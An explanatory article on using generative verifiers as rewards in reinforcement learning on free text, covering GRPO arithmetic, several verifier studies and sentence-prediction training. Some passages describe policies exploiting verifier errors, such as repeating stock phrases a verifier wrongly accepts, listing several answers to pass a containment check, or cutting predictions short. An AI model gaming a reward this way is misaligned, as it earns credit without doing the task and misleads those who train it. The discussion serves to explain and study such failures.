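# Generative verifiers as rewards for reinforcement learning on open-ended text, and what they cost

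## What is a generative verifier, and why use one as a reward?

A generative verifier is a language model that compares another model's output with a reference text and writes a verdict of match or mismatch. Developers turn these verdicts into rewards for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many outputs and each update makes the rewarded ones more likely. When the right answer is a number, a short program can check the output. Programs are much less reliable for a physics answer in words, a page of advice or the next sentence of an encyclopedia article, but a second language model can check these. This makes reinforcement learning possible on far more text, but the verifier must run once for every output produced in training, and a long training run can produce millions.

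### One update, step by step

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, such as a physics question, the policy generates a rollout, which is one complete output, usually a chain of thought (the reasoning before an answer) followed by the answer. The policy's word choices are partly random, so a second attempt at the same prompt gives a different rollout. Each prompt comes with a reference, the text that a good rollout should agree with, such as the answer key for an exam question. A verifier compares the rollout with the reference, and the binary reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

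Researchers call this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making the method popular. Older methods trained a reward model on people's preferences between outputs, whereas RLVR needs only prompts with reference answers and a way to compare outputs with them. The reward carries little information, though. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) put it at one bit per rollout, even though a rollout can run to thousands of words.

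A common algorithm for turning those bits into updates, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network alongside the policy, typically of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, takes the group's average reward as the expectation, and scores each rollout by its distance from the average:

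advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for one question and two of them match the reference. The matching rollouts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each matching rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the other six has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or part of a word), then adjusts the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the policy. The procedure doesn't identify the step where a failed solution went wrong, so it also makes any sound reasoning in that solution less probable.

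The same arithmetic for other groups of eight:

| Matches out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both count heavily. The choice of 1 and 0 as rewards is mostly a convenience. *UloRL* (2025), a training recipe for models with very long outputs, uses them instead of 1 and −1 because the average reward then equals the policy's accuracy. The advantages are the same either way, since the formula cancels any change of scale.

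When all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (In practice the formula has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) According to Gupta and Joshi, such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes, and a GRPO variant named DAPO filters them out. Filtering doesn't save the cost of running the verifier, because it takes all eight verdicts to identify such a group. One precaution is to remove questions that are likely to produce these groups in advance. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each candidate question eight times, and dropped the questions that it got wrong every time or right every time.

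The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related algorithms, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

### Why a program is not enough

For mathematics and code, the verifier is usually a program. For code, it can run tests. For mathematics, a rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the rollout, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer.

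Each of those steps can fail, and Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples from the company's own public ranking of language models. The ranking's old checker looked for one exact closing sentence, so a model that ended with "So it's 1/9" scored zero even if the answer was right. The conversion step failed on the percent sign in "100%", and the comparison step treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. When Hugging Face switched to a better checker, Math-Verify, the same models' average score on hard mathematics problems rose by 4.66 points. Math-Verify can fail too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that adding a full stop after a correct expression can make Math-Verify reject it.

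A programmer can fix a rule-based checker that mishandles a full stop, but free text is harder to check because there is no obvious limit to the number of ways to write a correct answer. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about the work needed to push a 1 kg box one metre across a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The reference answer is "4.9 J". A model answered "4.9 N·m", and the rule-based checker marked it wrong, although a joule is a newton-metre. In another of their examples, the reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the checker rejected a model's answer that gave both pressures in a full sentence, the second as 26.32.

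One could keep adding rules, such as one for joules and another for sentences about vapour pressure, but they would still miss some cases because equivalence can depend on the question. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, point out that 0.5π and 90° are the same answer in a geometry problem, but a program can't determine this from the two strings alone. The checkers they tested rejected 14% of correct answers on average, even in mathematics, where such checkers should do best. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) describes rules as strong where answers have one unambiguous form. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with each kind of verifier and found that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important as answers get harder to verify.

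### Scores and written verdicts

A language model can be turned into a verifier in two ways. To build a discriminative verifier, developers fine-tune the model as a classifier on correct and incorrect solutions, so that it maps a problem and a solution to a score between 0 and 1 without writing any text. A generative verifier still predicts the next token, as language models normally do, and its verdict is part of the text it writes.

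In August 2024, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), mostly a Google DeepMind project, named this kind of verifier and gave it its first thorough test. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. A second version checked the solution line by line in a chain of thought before answering. Since one check can contain a mistake, they usually sampled 32 and averaged the scores.

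One of the paper's examples shows how written reasoning can help. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for the pair. The solution being checked overlooked the word "each" and priced the pair at $8 instead of $16, so it concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked through the prices, found the error and scored it 0.0015. This example is hand-picked, but the generative verifier also did better in aggregate. On a standard set of grade-school math problems, using it to choose the best of several candidate solutions raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%, a higher share than with the discriminative verifier.

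Zhang and colleagues used their verifier to rank finished solutions, not to reward a policy during training. Its prompt contained no reference solution; reference solutions were used only to produce better training examples for the verifier. Others took the step of using generative verifiers as rewards. *RLPR* (2025) traces a line from generative reward models, which are language models that judge the quality of rollouts, to the 2025 verifiers that compare a rollout with a known answer, including the small one that Ma and colleagues trained for *General-Reasoner*. Having the reference in the prompt should make the task much easier, because a verifier that knows what a joule is can accept "4.9 N·m" without solving the problem about the box.

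Papers differ on where to draw the line between generative and discriminative verifiers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) draws it between textual judgments and numerical scores, so a model that writes only "Yes" or "No" is generative, as it is for Zhang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues classify a model that gives its judgment without any reasoning as discriminative, which affects how to read their report that one type is easier to fool than the other.

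A generative verifier normally gives a reward of 1 or 0, however much it writes. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) criticises this as too coarse to guide training well. The alternative is a soft reward between 0 and 1, such as the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes".

### Three things called open-ended text

Papers use "open-ended" and "general-domain" for quite different material, and a verdict of 0 does not mean the same thing in all of them.

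Short free-form answers are the closest to mathematics. A right answer exists, and the difficulty is recognising it when it is worded differently. The questions come from physics, chemistry, finance or history, and the answer is a phrase, a list or a quantity with units. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* that the experiments in several well-known attempts to take RLVR beyond mathematics, including *General-Reasoner* and *RLPR*, used only answers of about ten words. One related method is limited to answers of fewer than seven tokens, according to *RLPR*.

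People mostly ask chatbots for long responses, such as advice, explanations, summaries and essays. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a reply to a harmful request, which should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. Such a prompt has no single right answer, and the reference is just one good response. In their training data, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the references. Two excellent responses may have little in common, so a mismatch with the reference is weak evidence that a rollout is bad.

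Ordinary documents can be used for training without questions or answer keys. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, a project at the Chinese company Tencent. They split web text into sentences and had the policy reason about what comes next and write its prediction. A generative verifier compared the prediction with the real continuation, which served as the reference, and gave 1 if the two had the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Training data is plentiful because any decent text will do and nobody has to annotate it. But a document could sensibly continue in many ways, so a reward of 0 means only that the prediction didn't match the meaning of what the author wrote.

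So a verifier that works well on ten-word physics answers may not work well on essays or on predictions of the next line of an encyclopedia.

### Wrong verdicts, and the price of right ones

A verifier can reject a correct output, like "4.9 N·m" (a false negative), or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers mostly produce false negatives and generative verifiers more often produce false positives, with exceptions for both.

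Under GRPO, either mistake directly affects the policy update. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, two were correct. If the verifier misses one of them, that rollout's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and training discourages a correct answer. If it misses both, all eight advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. If it catches both but also accepts one wrong rollout, all three get +1.29, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat the error along with the correct answers. False acceptances do the most harm when they are triggered by something the policy can reliably reproduce, such as a stock opening phrase. Such an exploitable error is rewarded every time, so training makes it more common.

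A large, careful verifier is more accurate but takes more compute. Rule-based checkers need very little: Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four of them on five machines without graphics processors. A generative verifier has to run a language model for each verdict, and the policy writes a fresh set of rollouts to be judged after every update. Li and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 512 prompts in a batch, so each batch needed 4,096 verdicts. Averaging 32 written checks per verdict, as Zhang and colleagues did when ranking solutions, would raise that to 131,072 passes through the verifier. Ma and colleagues considered a top model such as Gemini 2.0 the ideal judge of whether two answers agree, but ruled it out as too expensive for reinforcement learning at scale.

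## How does a generative verifier judge answers to questions?

Exam-style questions are the easiest for a generative verifier to judge because they have a known right answer. *General-Reasoner*, by Ma and colleagues, gives an example with the differential equation x·dy/dx + y = x²y². The reference answer is 1/y = −x² + Cx, where C is any constant, and the policy's answer is y = 1/(Cx − x²).

### One verdict, from rollout to reward

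First, a program extracts the final answer from the rollout. Ma and colleagues look for a boxed answer or a phrase such as "the solution is:". In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the policy put its answer on the last line and extract that line. In both systems the verifier never sees the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through a mistake still gets the reward.

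The program then fills in a prompt template with the question, the reference and the extracted answer. In the *General-Reasoner* template, Ma and colleagues tell the verifier to check only whether the two answers are equivalent, without redoing the question, and to finish with "Final Decision: Yes" or "Final Decision: No". Su and colleagues add a rule that anything unclear, incomplete or ambiguous counts as a mismatch.

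For the differential equation, the verifier then copies out both answers, rearranges the reference into y = 1/(Cx − x²), states that this is what the policy wrote, and ends with "Final Decision: Yes". A program finds that closing phrase and turns the yes or no into a number, which GRPO uses as the reward.

### Reasoning first, or the label at once

The *General-Reasoner* verifier writes a chain of thought before its label, while Su and colleagues' verifier outputs only the label. A chain of thought is useful for the differential equation because the verifier can work through the algebra instead of having to recognise the equivalence in a single step. Other questions leave little to work out. One exam question in Su and colleagues' data quotes Laozi on knowing the world without leaving one's door. The reference answer is that this view "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding",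 and the verifier only has to check whether the answer says that.

Neither group ran the same verifier with and without written reasoning, so their results don't settle which is more accurate. Su and colleagues call it an open question how much written reasoning helps when the verifier has a reference and judges only the conclusion. They used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to write out more reasoning, without example reasoning to imitate, and it did worse than their plain one. That may reflect the training method more than the value of reasoning.

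A verifier that writes a chain of thought before its label generates many more tokens per verdict than one that outputs only the label. When the verifier outputs only the label, the label's probability can serve as a graded score. After a chain of thought, the label usually repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is close to 0 or 1. Getting a graded score then requires averaging several samples, and Zhang and colleagues used 32.

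### General-Reasoner

Ma and colleagues started from WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million instructions from educational sites and forums. They recovered the questions with human-written answers from the original web pages and had Gemini 1.5 Pro select those with short, checkable answers, which left about 1 million. They then dropped mathematics problems below university level because these would have dominated the set. The filter based on Gemini 2.0 Flash's eight attempts at each question left about 230,000, in subjects from physics to finance.

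Those eight attempts, together with Gemini's judgments of whether each one matched the reference, also became the training data for the verifier. The verifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which belongs to the Qwen family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than any of the policies it was meant to train, which had 4 to 14 billion.

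The reward is not quite binary. A rollout from which the program can't extract an answer gets −0.5. A rollout that passes verification gets

reward = 1 − 0.05 × min(10, |length of reference − length of answer|)

so a correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1. The paper gives no value for an answer that the verifier rejects, though 0 is the natural reading. Ma and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to discourage long generations, but as written it compares the answer with the reference, so an answer that is too short loses reward too. The correct vapour-pressure answer from the previous section, a full sentence against a reference of two numbers with units, would earn the minimum of 0.5.

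Under GRPO this small penalty can have a large effect. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are correct, seven have exactly the length of the reference and one is one unit longer. The rewards are seven 1s and one 0.95. With a binary reward, the policy would learn nothing from this group. With the penalty, the longer answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. This happens because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the difference.

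Training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, from 47.7% to 58.9%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 53.3% to 66.6%. Both scored higher than the versions Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions (57.0% and 62.7%). The best model, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on TheoremQA, a test of applying university-level theorems (54.4% against 43.6%), but lower on MMLU-Pro (70.3% against 74.6%).

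Most of this improvement also occurred without the generative verifier. Ma and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 120 steps twice, once with their verifier and once with the rule-based checker Math-Verify. The model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 51.6% to 58.1% with rules and to 60.1% with the verifier. The two runs differed by only 0.4 points on mathematics and 0.4 on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. The rule-based run stopped improving at around step 60 while the other was still improving, so a longer comparison might have shown a wider gap.

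A two-point difference is surprisingly small given how many right answers the rules missed. In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, Math-Verify accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier 78.7%. One likely reason is that the rules missed lists and free text most often, so questions with more regular answers could still supply a usable signal. The tests were also multiple-choice or mathematical, the formats where rules do best. Because the sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, we can't use it to measure how often the trained verifier accepts a wrong one.

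### Do verifiers agree with people?

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked with ExamQA, a set of 638,000 college-level exam questions in Chinese covering at least 48 subjects. They deleted the wrong options to turn multiple-choice questions into free-form ones, then translated the questions into English with GPT-4o-mini. In the first version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, they estimated that only 45.4% of such multi-subject questions have a single-term numerical answer that rules can check. Even for their school mathematics problems, the share was only 60.3%.

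Before training anything, they checked whether different judges give the same verdicts when they have a reference. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters because most answers to hard questions are wrong. Two judges who each reject 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time, but their kappa will be 0. On 6,000 exam answers, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a kappa above 0.87. A majority vote over up to ten Qwen verdicts barely changed kappa, so Su and colleagues used one verdict per answer from then on.

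Agreement with people was a little lower. On 500 answers that humans had also graded, the Qwen model agreed with the human verdict 92.9% of the time (kappa 0.827) and GPT-4o 93.2% (kappa 0.834). Agreement was weakest in the applied sciences, which include medicine and agronomy, with kappas of 0.726 and 0.767. Even with the reference answer, both models disagreed with the human grader on about one answer in fourteen. The references in this test averaged about four words, so the result is a poor guide to longer answers.

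### A smaller verifier and a soft reward

A verifier with 72 billion parameters takes a lot of compute to run, and a smaller model from the same family would take less. But using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training could make the policy much worse. The untrained policy scored 15.0% on the exam questions, while one policy trained on the small model's soft rewards scored 10.9% and another ended at 0.3%. Su and colleagues suggest that the small model is underconfident, meaning it may assign a low probability to "match" for a correct answer even when its yes-or-no verdict would be right.

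Their remedy was to train the small model on the large model's verdicts. They trained a policy on 40,000 questions, sampled four rollouts for each, and kept all 160,000 of the large model's verdicts. Then they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce those verdicts, using no human labels. Because the rollouts came from a policy in the middle of training, they included the messy formatting and uneven quality found in the answers a verifier has to judge in practice.

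The resulting verifier can give a binary reward or a soft one. For the soft reward, Su and colleagues read off the probabilities that the verifier assigns to its two possible labels:

soft reward = P(match) ÷ (P(match) + P(mismatch))

If the verifier gives "match" a probability of 0.6 and "mismatch" 0.3, with the rest going to stray tokens, the reward is 0.67.

The table shows accuracy on the exam questions after training with each kind of reward. REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler relatives of GRPO that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. The last row appears only in Su and colleagues' 2025 version.

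| Algorithm | Rules | 72B verifier, binary | 72B verifier, soft | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

The generative verifiers beat the rules in every row, and the small one did about as well as its teacher. The evidence for soft rewards is weaker, since they scored higher than binary rewards in all six comparisons in the first three rows, by 1.5 to 5.3 points, but lower in both comparisons in the fourth, once by only 0.1. They made almost no difference in school mathematics, where GRPO with the small verifier reached 64.8% with binary rewards and 64.0% with soft ones. Most of the verifier's soft rewards for mathematics are nearly binary. On 3,000 rollouts for competition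 problems, 91% were either below 0.1 or at least 0.9.

When the verifier is in doubt, a soft reward can provide a training signal where a binary one would provide none. Suppose the verifier rejects all eight rollouts in a group but gives seven of them 0.02 and the eighth, a half-right answer, 0.30. GRPO then gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65. But because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the eighth would get the same advantage if its score were 0.03, a difference that could easily be noise. This division also largely corrects for scores that are all too low but in the right order, which may explain the results for the underconfident 7-billion-parameter model. Its soft rewards ruined training under REINFORCE and RLOO, but under GRPO the policy reached 27.1%, about the same as with the 72-billion-parameter model's soft rewards.

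These results look better than they should for two reasons. First, Su and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter policy beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 22.6%, but the policy had been trained on 30,000 questions from the same exam collection and the larger model had not. Fine-tuning the small model on the answers, without reinforcement learning, already reached 23.1%. Second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test. A policy trained to score well with this model, or with the small verifier trained on its judgments, would do well on the test even where those judgments were wrong. On standard benchmarks, whose answers are mostly numbers or option letters, the small verifier's lead over rules under RLOO was 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 in general subjects, compared with 3.7 on the exam questions. Gains normally shrink somewhat on unfamiliar tests, so it is hard to tell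 how much of the difference comes from the grader.

### More data made the rules worse

In one experiment, Su and colleagues varied the number of training questions. The 2025 version of their paper gives fuller results and shows that these runs used RLOO with binary rewards, so soft rewards did not affect the outcome.

| Training questions | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
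| Exam questions, rules | 26.2 | 24.0 | 20.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Exam questions, 7B verifier | 30.8 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| School mathematics, rules | 58.2 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 51.7 |
| School mathematics, 7B verifier | 63.4 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 65.0 |

More data helped with the generative verifier, but with rules, accuracy on the exam questions fell each time data was added. After 100,000 questions, the policy trained with rules was barely better than before training. In mathematics, the rules worked for a while and then failed too.

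The papers don't show what the failing policies wrote, so the cause is uncertain. One possible cause is false negatives, which accumulate with more training. Another is that the policy found something the rules wrongly reward. The 2025 version describes its rule as a check for whether the reference appears in the answer, which a policy could satisfy by listing several possibilities. Decline isn't inevitable, since Ma and colleagues' rule-based run levelled off without falling, on questions they had selected for short, checkable answers.

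### When the answer is a matrix

Meta's *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tested verifiers on answers that are much harder to compare: equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. The project's training set, the Principia Collection, has 248,748 synthetic graduate-level problems. In one example, Math-Verify did not recognise −4in and −4ni as equal because the symbols were in a different order and i was typeset with different code.

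To compare verifiers, the Meta team collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Human annotators settled 168 of them. The team then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three of the verifiers, on the Principia Collection and on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The model's average score across tests with all kinds of answers was 13.31 before training, and the last two columns give its average after training.

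| Verifier | Agreement with humans on disputed answers | Score after DeepScaleR | Score after Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 5.95% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| *General-Reasoner* verifier (1.5B) | 82.74% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The team prompted GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to act as a verifier without any special training. The choice of verifier made less than two points of difference on competition problems, but whether training worked at all on the Principia Collection depended on it.

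Math-Verify was right in 5.95% of the sampled cases and o3 in the other 94.05%. The sample contains only cases where the two disagreed, so exactly one was right each time, and Math-Verify's figure makes it look less accurate than it is. Neither figure measures how often these verifiers err on ordinary answers.

The *General-Reasoner* verifier agreed with the annotators on more than four in five disputed answers, yet the policy trained with it ended up worse than before training, with its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, falling from 12.5% to 0.4%. The Meta team concludes that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. The kind of error probably matters as well as the number. About one in six of the answers this verifier accepted was wrong, and the policy may have been able to exploit some of these errors. Ma and colleagues had also trained the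 verifier on short answers from the web, so its training data included few matrices or piecewise functions. Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger general-purpose model, agreed with the annotators 92.26% of the time, and the Meta team recommends such models over specially trained verifiers for this kind of data.

The winning result is somewhat circular because GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the references. It attempted each problem eight times, and if it judged at least five of the answers equivalent, their shared answer became the reference. In effect, the policy learned to match GPT-OSS-120B's answers. But the policy's score also rose from 12.5% to 22.7% on AIME, whose problems GPT-OSS-120B neither wrote nor graded.

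A specially trained verifier can still outperform a prompted general-purpose model if it is trained on outputs from the policy it will judge. In a second set of experiments, the Meta team trained a reward model this way, and it worked better than training on other models' outputs or prompting GPT-OSS-120B. The result may not carry over exactly to single verdicts, because this reward model compared several rollouts with each other instead of judging them one at a time. But it is consistent with Su and colleagues' success in teaching a small verifier from a policy's own rollouts.

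### In a production model

Companies now use generative verifiers to train large commercial models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of which are used for each token. StepFun checks code by running it, and uses rules to check logic puzzles and formatting instructions. For science and mathematics, it uses GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. In a trial of 450 training steps on an internal model, this verifier beat plain Math-Verify by an average of 2.0%. StepFun doesn't break the figure down by test, but it is close to what Ma and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro and to Meta's result on competition problems.

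StepFun's verifier is stricter than the others because it checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Its prompt, originally in Chinese, tells it to reject any rollout that has no clear final answer or whose answer differs from the reference by more than rounding. If the answer matches, the verifier reads the reasoning and rejects the rollout for any error or contradiction. A question with several parts counts as correct only if every part is right. Checking the reasoning keeps lucky answers from passing, but it is much harder than comparing two expressions because the verifier must follow a graduate-level argument. StepFun doesn't report how much this extra check contributed to the 2.0%.

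For prompts without a single right answer, StepFun uses a second generative model to compare the policy's response with a fixed reference response and estimate the probability that the policy's is better. The reward is this estimate, minus a deduction for excessive length. A good response can therefore earn a high reward even if it takes a completely different approach from the reference. Responses with invented citations or overconfident claims get zero reward.

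## How can ordinary text serve as the reference?

In Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data (RLPT), a method from Li and colleagues, a model predicts each sentence of a document from the surrounding text. The actual sentence is the reference, so the document needs no separate answer key. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, and RLPT is meant to help models learn more from each document by using more compute on it.

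### From a document to a task

Li and colleagues collected text from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific preprints and discussion threads. They removed near-duplicates, masked personal information, removed anything that overlapped with their tests, and then used rules and a language model to filter out low-quality text. They also added question-and-answer data to strengthen mathematics, so the training material was not all plain documents.

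A standard program splits the text into sentences and drops the very short ones. Li and colleagues also tried having a language model cut the text into steps of reasoning, but saw no clear improvement. Each remaining sentence becomes the target of one of two tasks. In the next-sentence task, the policy sees everything that comes before the target. In the missing-sentence task it also sees the sentence after the gap, much as a programmer filling in a line of code can see what follows. For both tasks the policy reasons step by step and then writes its prediction between two markers. Training mixes the tasks and maximises

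objective = average reward on next sentences + λ × average reward on missing sentences

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, so the missing-sentence task always has the smaller weight. Li and colleagues suggest adjusting λ to suit the intended use. They don't report the value they chose, or what either task achieves alone.

A model fresh from pre-training is bad at following instructions like these, so Li and colleagues begin with a "cold start", three passes of ordinary fine-tuning on example instructions and responses. They then train with GRPO, sampling eight rollouts per prompt. A rollout can run to 8,192 tokens, so the policy may write thousands of words of reasoning to predict a single sentence.

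### What counts as a match

The verifier in RLPT receives the reference and the prediction but not the preceding text. It compares their meaning rather than their wording and outputs only "Score: 1" or "Score: 0", with no chain of thought.

At first, Li and colleagues required the prediction to have exactly the same meaning as the next sentence. This failed because sentences carry very different amounts of information. One sentence in a mathematical text may hold a single formula and another the whole solution to a subproblem. The policy's predictions often covered several real sentences, and the verifier rejected them because they contained more than the next sentence. These false negatives disrupted training, and the policy improved little on mathematics tests.

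The fix was to give the verifier the next several sentences of the text as the reference and ask whether the prediction matches the beginning of that passage. With this prefix rule, the training signal was steadier, the policy wrote longer responses, and its test scores rose further.

Suppose a document explains that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the air pressure, and that air pressure falls with altitude. It continues: "Water therefore boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Pasta takes longer to cook there." Here are the rewards that five possible predictions should earn under each rule:

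| Prediction | Strict rule | Prefix rule |
|---|---|---|
| Water therefore boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. | 1 | 1 |
| So the boiling point of water is lower at high altitude. | 1 | 1 |
| Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so pasta takes longer to cook there. | 0 | 1 |
| On top of Everest, air pressure is about a third of its value at sea level. | 0 | 0 |
| Water therefore boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. | 0 | 0 |

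The prefix rule fixes the scoring of the third prediction but not the fourth. The fourth is true and would fit the document well, but it receives the same reward as the false statement below it.

The rule may also have a loophole, since it sets no minimum length for predictions. A prediction that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so a policy could learn to end its predictions early. The longer responses that Li and colleagues observed don't rule this out, because a response includes the reasoning as well as the prediction.

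An earlier form of the rule needed only a short program to check it, not a language model. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the start of the real continuation byte for byte and ended at a token boundary. RLPT needs a generative verifier because it accepts any wording with the right meaning.

### One bit for many valid continuations

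Under GRPO, the zero reward for the Everest sentence discourages the model from producing it. Suppose three of eight rollouts predict the lower boiling point, four predict the sentence about Everest, and one makes the false claim. The three matches each get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five each get −0.77, whether they are true or false.

Some of this evens out over many documents, since another author may well have written about Everest. But the reward still favours always predicting the most common continuation. If 60% of authors would continue with the boiling point and 40% with Everest, a policy that always predicts the boiling point earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that predicts each as often as authors write it averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Ordinary next-token training would instead teach the model the 60–40 split.

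Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival training method in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, object to this whole family of methods. They argue that matching one of many valid continuations is a poor substitute for a verified answer. The objection is weaker when the preceding text nearly determines what comes next. In Li and colleagues' example of a rollout, from a derivation of a Fourier transform, the sentence before the gap already gives both parts of an integral, and little remains except to combine them. In a news story or a conversation, all eight rollouts could easily fail to match the reference, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

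A graded reward could reduce the problem. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) rewards several plausible continuations according to how close each is in meaning to the real one. The Everest sentence might then get some reward, though still less because it differs from the real text.

In one experiment in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a project at Meta, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) dropped the test of whether the policy's continuation matches the real one. They point out that a match is sometimes undesirable, because the real continuation may be badly written, unsafe or false. Instead, GPT-OSS-120B compared the policy's continuations in pairs and chose the more coherent one, or the more factual one if both were coherent. This training raised a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a set of standard tests from 47.6% to 50.8%, while ordinary training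 on the same collection of text lowered it to 46.8%. The trained model's continuations also beat the original model's in 86.3% of comparisons, but GPT-OSS-120B judged those too, with the same prompt as in training.

Comparing every pair of 16 rollouts takes 120 calls to the judge, while a match test would take 16. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues got worse results when they compared all the rollouts with just one of them.

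### What RLPT achieved

Li and colleagues' main results are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained. MMLU is an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before training | After cold start | After RLPT | Gain from RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.6 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 3.0 |
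| MMLU-Pro | 16.0 | 59.7 | 64.8 | 5.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 17.7 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 8.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.3 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 6.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.5 | 21.9 | 27.2 | 5.3 |

The cold start made by far the largest difference, but much of that difference probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format. Ma and colleagues measured 51.6% on MMLU-Pro for the same base model, while Li and colleagues measured 16.0%. The fair comparison is therefore between the cold-start model and the RLPT model.

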